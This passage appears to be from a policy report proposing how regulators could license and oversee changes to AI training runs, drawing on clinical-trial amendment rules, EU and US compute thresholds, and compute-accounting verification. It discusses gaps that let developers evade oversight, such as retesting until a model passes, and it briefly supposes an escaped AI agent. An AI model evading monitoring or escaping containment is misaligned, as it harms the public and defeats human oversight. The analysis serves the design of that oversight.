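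The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten the process. *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026), by the international law firm Jones Day, says an ordinary substantial modification can currently take up to 96 days. The Act would reduce that maximum to 47 days, or 33 if regulators had no questions. The Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026) also lists the removal of the extra 50 days for advanced therapies. A working party of the Council of the EU (2026) was due to discuss the clinical-trial provisions in July, and Metro.cz's *Biotech Act*, a Czech industry press release about a November meeting, still describes them as a proposal.

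The United Kingdom introduced its own new rules on 28 April 2026. "Modification" has replaced "amendment" as the official term, according to *The approvals process for modifications (amendments)*, from the Health Research Authority (HRA). *Clinical trials for medicines*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), describes four categories of modification.

| UK category | What it covers | What the sponsor must do |
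|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial modification | Changes likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the data | Wait for approval, normally within 35 days of a check that takes up to 7 days |
| Route B substantial modification | Listed changes that the regulator considers lower risk | Wait for automatic approval within 14 days, or up to 35 if an ethics committee must review the change |
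| Modification of an important detail | Listed changes that authorities need to know about for oversight, such as a new contact for the sponsor | Make the change, then notify the authorities |
| Minor modification | Other changes without a substantial impact | Make the change and keep a record |

The sponsor chooses the category and documents its reasons if it chooses Route B. The term "automatic" is slightly misleading, because the MHRA checks that the change qualifies and can carry out a full review. The listed changes include amendments that American or European regulators have already accepted, based on the same documents, for a drug that people have taken before. A sponsor can't use Route B, even for a listed change, if it knows of a significant new safety concern about the drug.

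MHRA's *Modification types* (2026) also requires a sponsor that submits several changes together to use the route for whichever change needs the most scrutiny, so bundling a serious change with trivial ones doesn't get it through faster. If the changes would depart so far from the original approval that the study was effectively a new trial, the sponsor should apply for a new approval. The guidance sets no numerical threshold for this, but comparing changes with the original approval addresses a weakness of the nuclear rule, under which a licensee compares each change only with the current plant.

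Early evidence on Route B is encouraging but limited. According to MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2026), applications in a six-month pilot took an average of 7 days to process, against a target of 14. The pilot covered only 26 applications, all from volunteer sponsors.

### Amendments and deviations

An amendment is a change that the sponsor plans and submits before making it. A protocol deviation is a departure from the protocol, which researchers often discover only afterwards. For example, a nurse may forget to take a blood sample, or a clinic may enrol somebody who is too old for the study.

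The FDA's regulations don't define "protocol deviation". FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) proposes to adopt an international definition of the term as "any change, divergence, or departure" from the design or procedures in the protocol. An important deviation is one that might significantly affect the study data or a subject's rights, safety or well-being. The FDA published this guidance as a draft in December 2024 and still listed it as a draft in August 2026. Its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version.

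Important deviations include giving a participant the wrong dose, failing to carry out a safety test, and revealing too early which treatment someone is receiving. A visit slightly outside the scheduled dates usually isn't important. The standard for an important deviation is close to the European one for a substantial modification, so regulators judge planned and accidental changes by much the same effects.

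The draft cites the second revision of ICH E6, the international standard for conducting trials, which has since been replaced by a third, E6(R3). The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, adopted it in January 2025. Under E6(R3), investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site, must document deviations and should depart from the protocol deliberately only to remove an immediate hazard. The sponsor must decide which deviations would be important in its trial. It should also set acceptable ranges for the factors that matter most to the trial's quality, and check for a systemic problem if a result falls outside its range.

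Some deviations are deliberate. An investigator might ask to enrol one patient who is slightly over the age limit. The FDA treats this as a deviation, but the investigator must first get the review board's approval and should also get the sponsor's. The FDA expects such requests to be rare, because a good protocol already allows reasonable flexibility. HHS, the US health department, cites a 2008 inspection manual that describes a deviation as generally unplanned and not intended as a "systematic change". A clinic that wanted to admit older patients routinely would need an amendment. Similarly, an AI developer that mistakenly sent a model's reasoning to a grader for an hour would have deviated from its training plan, and would have to request a change if it wanted to leave the setting on.

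Under the draft, investigators would report every protocol deviation they know of to the sponsor and highlight the important ones. But the FDA doesn't want every paperwork error reported as a deviation. A missing signature on a clinic's list of staff duties needs correcting, but it isn't a protocol deviation if the protocol never mentions the list. Counting such errors would inflate the number of deviations and make serious problems harder to spot.

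When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it may consider the number and type of deviations. If the sponsor enrolled the wrong patients or lost important measurements, the agency may conclude that the trial doesn't provide adequate evidence, and the sponsor may have wasted years of work. An AI developer has no comparable reason to follow its training plan, because breaking the plan doesn't make the model work any worse and may make it work better.

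### How often protocols change

Sponsors often change their protocols, even though doing so is slow and costly. For *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (2024), Kenneth Getz and colleagues at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development examined 950 protocols from 16 drug companies and contract research organisations (firms that run trials for other companies). They found that 76 per cent had at least one amendment, up from 57 per cent in the centre's 2015 study. The average number of amendments rose from 2.1 to 3.3.

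Amendments took an average of 260 days from the company identifying the need for a change to receiving the last approval. Sites in the same trial spent an average of 215 days working from different versions of the protocol.

*The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (2016), an earlier study by the centre, found that the median direct cost of a substantial amendment was $141,000 in Phase 2 and $535,000 in Phase 3. The companies judged 45 per cent of substantial amendments to be avoidable, for example because the original design was flawed or the entry criteria excluded too many patients. Amendments prompted by new safety information or a regulator's request were harder to avoid.

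These figures come from companies that chose to take part, and "avoidable" is their own judgement in hindsight. Still, 260 days is far longer than the 49 days an ordinary European review can take, so the regulator's assessment probably accounts for only part of the delay. A large trial may need approval from ethics committees in many places, and each hospital then has to retrain its staff. An AI developer usually controls the whole training run and can change a setting everywhere at once, so its changes needn't take months.

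The avoidable amendments are more relevant to AI training. If poor preparation causes nearly half the changes in an industry that has written protocols for decades, an AI regulator should expect many avoidable requests at first. Charging for each request might encourage developers to plan better, but it would also give them a reason to classify more changes as minor.

### Approving a change before anyone needs it

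A sponsor can avoid some amendments by planning for the change in the original protocol. Under the eCFR, a sponsor that expects it may have to depart from the design of a Phase 2 or 3 trial should write the alternatives into the protocol at the outset. The rule's example is a short trial in which patients who don't respond to one treatment switch early to another.

Protocols for adaptive trials go further by specifying how researchers will change the trial as results come in. Suppose a trial compares three doses of a drug with a placebo. The protocol might require researchers to analyse the results after 200 patients, drop any dose that performs below a stated level, and assign later patients to the remaining groups. Researchers who drop a dose under this rule are following the protocol, so they don't need to amend it.

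Looking at the results repeatedly creates more chances to be misled. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of concluding that a useless drug works. If they test for an effect halfway through and again at the end, and accept a 5 per cent risk each time, the overall risk rises to about 8 per cent. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14 per cent. They can correct for this by accepting a smaller risk at each test. With two tests, accepting about 2.9 per cent each time keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. The statisticians have to work out the correction beforehand, because it depends on how many times they will look at the results and what they will do with them.

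The same problem would arise if an AI developer could keep retesting a model until it passed. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If it takes five independent tests and needs to pass only one, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A training plan that lets the developer continue once the model passes a test should therefore fix the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them.

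The FDA has a separate system for medical devices that contain AI. A company may want to retrain its software regularly, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the agency. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without another submission.

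Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan contains:

- **a description of modifications**, which specifies each change the company intends to make
- **a modification protocol**, which sets out the data and methods it will use to develop and test the changes, the results they must achieve, and how it will release the update
- **an impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

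For example, a company whose software checks scans for signs of lung cancer could plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, test it on scans it hasn't seen, and release the update only if it misses no more cancers than before. A version that also looked for heart disease would normally fall outside the plan, because it would give the device a new purpose. The company would also generally need the FDA's agreement to change the plan itself, for example by lowering the pass mark.

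The FDA authorised such a plan in February 2020, before the law mentioned them. The plan covered future modifications to software from Caption Health that guides a user through an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the FDA authorised the software at the same time. This shows that the FDA can review a product and its likely changes together. To find out whether pre-approved updates are as safe as those the FDA reviews individually, researchers would have to compare how both perform in hospitals.

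An AI training plan could use the same structure. Microsoft AI, for example, doubled the length limit on its model's attempts four times during RL. A developer could list all four increases in its plan, commit to running specified capability tests after each, and continue only if the results stayed within the forecast. The regulator would make one decision instead of four. This approach would work less well for a change of purpose, such as adding tasks that teach a model to attack computer systems. It also depends on having a reliable test. The cancers that scanning software misses are fairly easy to count, but nobody has an equally good measure of everything a general-purpose model might do.

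### How far the comparison with AI training holds

People have to approve drug trials and AI training before they know how risky the work is. Medical regulators deal with this by asking for more evidence as the work proceeds. According to GovInfo's *21 CFR § 312.23* (2011), an older edition of the federal rules, the information a sponsor must provide depends on the drug's novelty, how much others have studied it, its known or suspected risks and the phase of development. Amendments with new protocols should build logically on earlier submissions and include further supporting evidence. Capability checkpoints would similarly give an AI regulator further evidence.

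But a trial begins with a small number of people and often a low dose, so if the drug is dangerous, the researchers can stop before many people have taken it. AI developers can similarly start with smaller models, though the results can be misleading, as they were when Microsoft AI compared data mixtures. The size of a training stage is also a poor guide to its potential harm. An RL stage may use far less compute than pretraining and still be the first time the model can run code, so the lighter rules for Phase 1 shouldn't automatically apply to the smallest training stage.

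Trial subjects also agree to take part. Researchers must explain the risks to them, tell them about significant new ones, and let them leave at any time. A patient whose hospital lost its computer systems to an escaped AI agent would not have agreed to that risk. An AI regulator would have to protect people outside the project who don't know the training run exists.

The American procedure for amending a study would be hard to copy for training runs. A sponsor can go ahead with a change without waiting for the FDA because a review board has to approve it first. Training runs have no equivalent board, so if a legislature copied only the FDA's part, a developer could begin a dangerous change as soon as it had filed the amendment.

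Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians. The committee can see which patients received the drug, while the researchers can't, and it can recommend stopping the trial if too many patients are being harmed. Its members shouldn't have a financial stake in the result. The outside assessors that OpenAI brought in during November 2026 have some of the same access, but under an agreement with the company. A regulator would need to appoint or at least approve the assessors, and require the developer to act when they found a serious problem.

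AI developers can often undo a change more fully than the sponsors of drug trials can. The MHRA sometimes lets a sponsor make a modification before meeting a condition of its approval. If the sponsor misses the deadline for meeting the condition, it must reverse the modification, but it can't remove the effects of a drug that patients have already taken. An AI developer can delete the altered model and return to a checkpoint from before the change, provided that nobody has copied the model and it hasn't acted outside its sandbox.

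## Deciding whether a change is material

A change to a training run is material if the developer must get the regulator's approval before making it. Nuclear and medical regulators have had decades to work out which changes are material, while AI regulators have much less precedent to draw on. A few existing AI rules set a threshold at which further training makes a model count as a different one. Those thresholds are an obvious place to start, although officials chose them for other purposes.

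### One-third and one-quarter

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it. A company that takes somebody else's model and trains it further can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's FAQ on its July 2025 guidelines, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

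The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the technology-law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that authorities judge this case by case and generally presume a significant change above one-third. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the figure an "indicative criterion" in its summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

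A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this limit as a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The illustrative plan's total is 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.3 × 10^25, seven times the fixed limit. Two companies could therefore make the same modification to the same model and face different limits because only one of them knew or could estimate the original compute.

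The one-third test doesn't apply to the company that trained the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that anything the original provider does to develop a large pretraining run further is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer could therefore double the compute of its own run without triggering the test.

The American figure comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It was an export control intended to keep the most advanced chips and models away from countries such as China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before companies were due to comply with most of it.

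The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. But a company could have taken an open model, added a great deal of private training and exported the result without a licence. To prevent this, the rule withdrew the exemption if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher.

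Lawyers disagreed about what the reference figure meant. The official text on govinfo refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", which is about matching the most advanced published model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) interprets the figure as total training operations, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* interprets it as the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

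Suppose that model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations and a company added 5 × 10^25 of its own. The addition is 31 per cent of the open model's training, so on ArentFox Schiff's reading the company would need an export licence. It is only 24 per cent of the new total, so if Perkins Coie's "total" includes the addition, the company would not need one. A training licence with a 25 per cent threshold therefore has to state what the percentage is of.

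The rule also used 25 per cent for something closer to a licence condition. A data-centre operator could apply for an authorisation to receive large numbers of advanced chips. Outside a list of allied countries, the operator could not train a controlled model without permission. It could fine-tune one using no more than 25 per cent of the original model's training operations, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The operator had to keep records for five years and tell the Bureau if it failed to meet any requirement, and it could lose the authorisation. This was an enforceable compute limit, but its purpose was to control where companies trained models, and it did not restrict what they trained them on.

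The rule's threshold for model-generated data is also worth borrowing. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model (a "teacher"), the developer had to count the compute used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the compute used to train it too. The European counting methods described earlier leave out the compute used to train a teacher. A licence could treat the use of a new teacher above the 10 per cent share as a reason to review the change.

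These figures all compare later training with an existing model to determine who has legal duties or who may export what. None of them governs a run in progress. A regulator supervising a run wants to know whether its reasons for approving the run still hold, and they may hold for one run but not for another that passes the same compute test.

### The words other rules use

Other rules describe the threshold in words. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. SB 53 is more specific about compute, counting fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications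 towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An annual review would be little use for a training run that lasts weeks, and SB 53's reports are due only at deployment.

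OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the most useful wording. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, the company promises to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident. This test depends on how a change affects the reasons for the original decision, not on the size of the change.

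OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exemption spares OpenAI from updating a report on a model it is about to supersede. In a training licence, a similar exemption would let a developer leave a change unexplained if it was about to make a bigger one.

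The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applicants. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, quotes the definition as covering a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the part of the definition about intended purpose can't be applied to it. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, notes the same difficulty with AI agents in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

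### An illustrative procedure

The following procedure combines numbers with questions about the safety case. It is an invented example, and no regulator uses it.

1. **Look up the item.** If the licence fixes it, the change is material, unless the licence already allows it. If the item has a tolerance band or is recorded only, continue.
2. **Apply the numerical triggers.** If the change takes any quantity outside its band, it is material.
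3. **Ask four questions about the safety case.** Could the change raise the model's capability beyond the forecast on which the approval rested? Could it create a hazard that nobody assessed? Does it weaken a safeguard or the monitoring? Does it undermine the evidence, or a method of evaluation? If the answer to any of them is yes, the change is material.
4. **Add the change to earlier ones.** Repeat the numerical check and the four questions for the whole run as it would now be, compared with the plan the regulator approved.

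If the change passes every step, the developer may make it and must log the reasons. The figures in the numerical check are assumptions chosen to make the examples work.

| Quantity | Movement allowed without approval |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Up to 10% above the plan |
| RL compute | Up to 25% above the plan |
| Total compute | Up to 10% above the plan |
| Each broad data share | Up to 5 percentage points either way, in every stage |

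The limit on total compute stops a developer from using both of the other compute allowances in full, which would put the total 13 per cent above the plan.

A real regulator would need better grounds for its bands. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a method that could help, although they intend it for deciding when a modified model counts as new. Researchers would alter several models by different amounts, test each before and after, and check whether the size of the alteration predicts the change in abilities. A licence applicant could run a similar test on smaller models by raising RL compute by 10, 25 and 50 per cent and measuring the effect on the listed hazards. The band would then extend only as far as the results stayed within the forecast.

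Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the effect of a given amount of fine-tuning will differ between training methods, and they doubt anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far it can change a model. Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but consider them much less suitable for tracking particular levels of capability. A change can therefore stay inside every band and still matter, so the four questions come after the arithmetic.

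A change to a training plan can be material even when the plan's numbers barely change. A better set of science problems late in pretraining could raise capability above the forecast with hardly any extra compute. If the safety case considered only one copy of the model working alone, software-repair tasks in which hundreds of copies cooperate would create a hazard that nobody assessed, even though "software repair" is on the approved list. Moving the RL stage to a cluster that records only one attempt in ten would weaken monitoring.

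A change to the training plan can make test results less informative, and this effect is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the developer moves safety training earlier, so that the model is already trained to refuse dangerous questions when the biology test is run. The model scores close to zero because it refuses to answer, and the developer can no longer use the score to judge its biology capabilities. The safety training may be desirable, but the developer has to arrange another test before relying on the result.

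Engineers shouldn't have to answer the four questions every time they change a batch size. For items that are only recorded, they could answer once for a whole class of changes and revisit their answers if something unusual happened.

### Six changes to the illustrative plan

| Proposed change | Effect on the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more pretraining tokens | Total compute up 7.7% | No approval, if the extra data contains no biological sequences |
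| RL compute doubled | Total compute up 23% | Approval |
| Code raised from 20% to 30%, web pages cut to 50% | Compute unchanged | Approval |
| Biological sequences raised from 0.1% to 0.5% | Broad shares can stay the same | Approval |
| Restart after a hardware fault | Some compute repeated | No approval |
| RL compute raised by 20% three times | RL up 73%, total up 17% | Approval from the second rise |

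Adding 10 per cent more tokens takes pretraining from 30 trillion to 33 trillion. Pretraining compute rises to 5.94 × 10^25 FLOP and total compute to 7.54 × 10^25, both within their bands. At the nine-month doubling rate for algorithms, the 7.7 per cent increase in total compute is equivalent to about one month of algorithmic progress. Few forecasts are precise to within a month.

The original plan already uses its whole allowance of biological sequences. If the developer kept the same mixture, the extra 3 trillion tokens would contain another 3 billion tokens of sequences and break a fixed limit, so the developer would have to filter them out. The extra data could also push code outside its band. If all 3 trillion tokens were code, code would rise to 27 per cent of the whole run, well above the band.

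Doubling RL compute adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 8.6 × 10^25. A 25 per cent limit on growth in the total would allow this, even though the developer has doubled the stage in which the model learns to use tools and solve long problems. The one-third figure would be looser still, since RL could grow to almost two and a half times its declared size before the addition reached a third of the planned total. A separate band for RL catches the change. The regulator would then want to know how test scores had risen with RL compute so far, whether they were levelling off, and whether the containment arrangements could handle twice as many attempts.

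The increase in code is the most debatable case. Developers adjust their mixtures routinely, and many engineers would consider this change harmless. But it raises the amount of code from 6 trillion tokens to 9 trillion, which could affect the forecast of hacking ability that the safety case must include. Pretraining on more code may also help the model learn more from the later software-repair tasks. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at different stages affect one another. The same objection applies to a developer that checks its new mixture only against the pretraining forecast. The regulator might approve this change quickly, on condition that the developer runs an extra cyber test before RL begins.

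The timing of a change also matters. If the developer raised code to 30 per cent halfway through pretraining, the average for the whole run would be 25 per cent, just inside the band, but the model would still finish pretraining on a mixture with more code. The band therefore applies in every stage.

The rise in biological sequences adds 120 billion tokens, which take about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on, or 0.3 per cent of the run's compute. A change this small could stay within the bands on compute and broad data shares, but it is material because it exceeds the fixed limit. Approval might still be reasonable if, say, the developer wanted a model to help design medicines, but the developer would have to supply a new argument about biological risk.

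In the hardware case, suppose faulty chips spoil 2 trillion tokens' worth of training. The developer returns to the last good checkpoint and repeats the work with the same data and settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues class hardware changes that leave a model's output unaffected as changes that cannot substantially alter its behaviour. Replacing the chips and repeating the work should therefore produce the model the regulator expected. The repeated work uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6.7 per cent of the pretraining budget and within the band.

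Repeating the training lost to a second fault of the same size would exceed the band, although the model would have learned nothing extra. A sensible licence would leave exact repeats out of the band and count them in the separate tally of all compute used. A repeat should count as exact only if both the data and the computing setup are the same. If an RL run restarts after a fault on a replacement cluster with looser network rules, the developer has weakened a safeguard, and the fault does not excuse the change.

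### When small changes add up

If a developer raises RL compute by 20 per cent three times, it goes from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.92, then 2.30, then 2.76 × 10^25. Each rise is within the 25 per cent band when measured against the run as it stood just before. But the second rise takes RL compute to 44 per cent above the figure declared in the original plan, so under that comparison the developer has to stop and ask. A 25 per cent cap on total compute would not catch these rises, because even a fourth would leave the total only 24.5 per cent above the plan.

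Comparing changes with the approved plan prevents the drift that the nuclear rule allows, but the regulator then needs a rule for when to update that baseline. If every approval reset the whole baseline, a developer could renew all its allowances by requesting a trivial amendment. The regulator should update the baseline only for items it has reassessed. For example, after approving a doubling of RL, it could set a new RL figure and leave the data shares unchanged.

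Changes to different items are harder to combine. Suppose the developer adds 5 per cent more pretraining tokens, raises code's share of the data to 25 per cent and raises RL by 20 per cent. Total compute goes up by 8.4 per cent and every quantity stays inside its band. But the model trains on 31 per cent more code and then gets a longer RL stage that includes software repair. All three changes could increase its hacking ability. Because data shares and FLOP are measured in different units and can't be added together, the licensee has to ask the four questions about the combination.

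Tests of the model can provide a common unit. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring the original and the altered model on several broad abilities and adding up the differences:

d = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + … + |change in ability n|

If one alteration raises a coding score by 4 points and the next raises it by 3, the distance from the original is 7. The steps add up like this only while each ability keeps moving in the same direction. A regulator could set a limit on this distance and track how close a training run comes to it.

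For a safety licence, though, this measure has a serious flaw, because it gives the same total when five abilities each improve by 1 point as when virology alone improves by 5. The study also describes an alternative that takes only the largest single difference, which would be 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. The study favours the sum because its aim is to determine whether a model has changed broadly enough to count as new. A regulator worried about weapons should also track the largest rise in any hazardous ability. It should use narrow tests, because a score for science as a whole could hide a jump in virology.

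### Why "more than minimal" doesn't transfer

A simpler rule would borrow a phrase from nuclear licensing and require approval for any change that causes a "more than minimal" increase in risk. The phrase works for a reactor because the licensee starts with a calculated radiation dose, and a change may raise that dose by up to a tenth of the gap between it and the guideline without approval.

An AI developer could try to copy the calculation. Suppose the developer forecasts in its safety case that the model will answer 40 per cent of the questions in a biological-weapons test correctly, and the regulator treats 60 per cent as dangerous. A tenth of the gap is 2 percentage points, so a change would be minimal if it raised the score by 2 points or less.

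A change in a test score doesn't show how much the risk has changed. A rise from 40 to 42 per cent might make no practical difference, or the extra correct answers might cover the one step that had been stopping amateurs. The developer would also have to predict the effect before making the change, and even afterwards it would be hard to measure. On a 200-question test, a score of around 40 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could easily hide a 2-point rise or produce a false one. The original approval also rested on no agreed estimate of how likely the model was to cause harm, so there is no baseline for measuring an increase in risk.

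The best test of whether a change is material is whether the original safety case still covers the run, rather than whether the change increases risk. The developer can apply this test without estimating risk, by listing the safety case's premises and checking each one against the change. If one premise is that the model will have no internet access and the change adds some, the safety case no longer covers the run, whatever the true risk. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its framework, it records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A licence could require the developer to list such conditions for every premise before training starts.

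Feakins and colleagues give a further reason to keep using the safety case. They write that engineers in established industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, whereas most AI safety cases so far have concentrated on deployment. A developer that consulted its safety case before every significant change would be following the practice of those industries.

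Much still depends on judgement. A premise such as "the forecast is reliable for runs of about this size" doesn't settle whether a run with 15 per cent more compute is still about the same size. Some changes affect no part of the safety case because it doesn't cover the subject, which could mean that the change is harmless or that the safety case has a gap. The procedure treats a new hazard as material, but only after someone has thought of the hazard.

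Developers would also have a reason to write vague safety cases, because fewer changes would then count as material and go back to the regulator. For example, the argument "our tests will detect any dangerous ability" covers almost any change to the data, the compute or the tasks. The regulator therefore has to reject arguments that broad at the start.

A developer may be unable to tell whether a change is material. Treating every such change as material would repeat the mistake of the pre-1999 nuclear rule, but treating none of them as material would let developers proceed simply because they didn't know the effects. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A licence could apply the same caution to the few hazards named in the safety case and let the developer proceed under ordinary doubt elsewhere. For example, uncertainty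 about virology would stop a change, but the developer could go ahead despite uncertainty about the quality of the model's French.

### Who should decide first

Somebody has to work through the procedure before the regulator sees anything, and the choice of who does it affects which mistakes are likely.

The developer's own engineers are the natural candidates to decide whether a change is material. They know the run best and are already on shift, so they can close a loophole the same night they find it. Staff at US nuclear plants have made similar decisions since the 1960s. However, the developer's engineers benefit from deciding that a change is minor. The illustrative run would take about 20 days on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, each day spent waiting for an answer would cost $4.8 million.

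The likely error is therefore that the developer clears a material change as minor. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that has spent a week designing a fix will find it hard to imagine how the fix could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what an organisation has already decided, and a form with four questions could easily become one. Good faith doesn't always prevent mistakes, since the owner of San Onofre largely followed its procedure and still installed defective steam generators.

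If every proposed change went to the regulator first, the people classifying changes would have no money at stake. Officials would see requests from all the developers, so they could treat like cases alike and might notice when several companies had run into the same problem. But they would tend to hold up harmless changes, because the public blames a regulator for an accident it allowed and seldom notices a delay. Developers would respond by saving up changes or avoiding them, including repairs that make a run safer. A small office that received dozens of requests a week would probably start approving them without much thought, so developers would still have to wait and some harmful changes would get through.

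An independent reviewer could decide whether a change is material, instead of the developer or the regulator. A few specialists with access to the training run, but no shares in the company, could answer within hours. Medical research has a similar arrangement, in which a review board approves a change to a study before the sponsor makes it. But errors are harder to see when an independent reviewer decides. Reviewers depend on the developer for information, and if it also pays them, they may gradually adopt its views. The developer and the regulator may each check less carefully because they assume the reviewer has looked. Qualified people are also scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would review, or hope to.

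The strongest arrangement would divide the work by how much judgement it requires. The licensee can look up an item or check a percentage alone, because these are clerical tasks. When a change affects a premise of the safety case, an independent reviewer should countersign the answers to the four questions. The regulator should appoint the reviewer and pay them from a levy on developers. Material changes would go to the regulator, and so would any case where the licensee and the reviewer disagree.

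The regulator should also re-examine a random sample of the changes that others cleared as immaterial. If a developer had wrongly cleared 5 changes out of 50, checking 10 at random would have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The regulator could check a larger share on a developer's first licensed run, when its judgement is untested, and reduce that share if the developer's decisions prove sound.

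## Checking how much compute was used and for what

All the rules for changing a plan rely on the developer's log. If the developer logs a 40 per cent increase in compute as 8 per cent, the regulator will clear it unless somebody compares the log with the run itself. Compute is the easiest logged item to check against the run because it takes machines, electricity and time, which leave evidence outside the developer's records.

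### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a developer's chips could have done with the work the developer declared. The basic sum is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the declared work. Suppose the developer of the illustrative plan trains on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips perform about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the planned 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining should take about 78 days. If it took 100 days, the developer would have to explain the extra 22 days.

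An inspector can draw up the same kind of account for everything the chips did. In this invented example, the inspector has already confirmed the first three entries.

| Use of 20,000 chips over 90 days | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Declared pretraining | 1,560,000 |
| Tests of the model | 100,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 60,000 |
| Unexplained | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,800,000 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the unexplained chip-days could supply 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 per cent of the pretraining budget. The developer may have used them for small experiments, but it should have records of those.

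Inspectors can count chips and hours fairly directly, for example with an electricity meter on each server. Utilisation is much harder to establish. It can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so they perform more operations than the 6 × N × D rule counts.

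If the inspector knows utilisation only to within a tenth of its value, the true figure could be 44 per cent instead of 40. The developer could then have done 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training in the same 78 days, and the inspector would miss an excess of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the plan's RL budget.

An inspector can't enforce a tolerance band that is narrower than the measurement error. The illustrative procedure lets pretraining compute rise by 10 per cent, which is no larger than the error. If the inspector measured an excess of 5 per cent, the true excess could be about 15 per cent, or the developer could have used less compute than it planned. A wider band would be enforceable but would permit more compute. The regulator could instead require the developer to show that its safety case would still hold at about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 per cent above the top of the band.

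The training record gives a more precise figure than the physical count, because it lists the parameters and tokens. A developer that honestly records an 11 per cent excess has clearly broken a 10 per cent limit. The physical count limits how much compute a developer could hide by falsifying the record.

### Three ways to close the account

Baker and colleagues set out three methods of accounting for a cluster's compute, which inspectors could partly combine.

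One approach is to assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently, and to ask about any chip-hours left over. The illustrative pretraining run takes 37.5 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the inspector assumed that a competent developer would reach 50 per cent, the declared work would account for only 30 million of them, and an honest developer would face questions about the other 7.5 million. If the inspector assumed 40 per cent and the developer had reached 50 without disclosing it, the developer could do a quarter more work than it had declared without raising suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable efficiency and helping honest developers to reach it.

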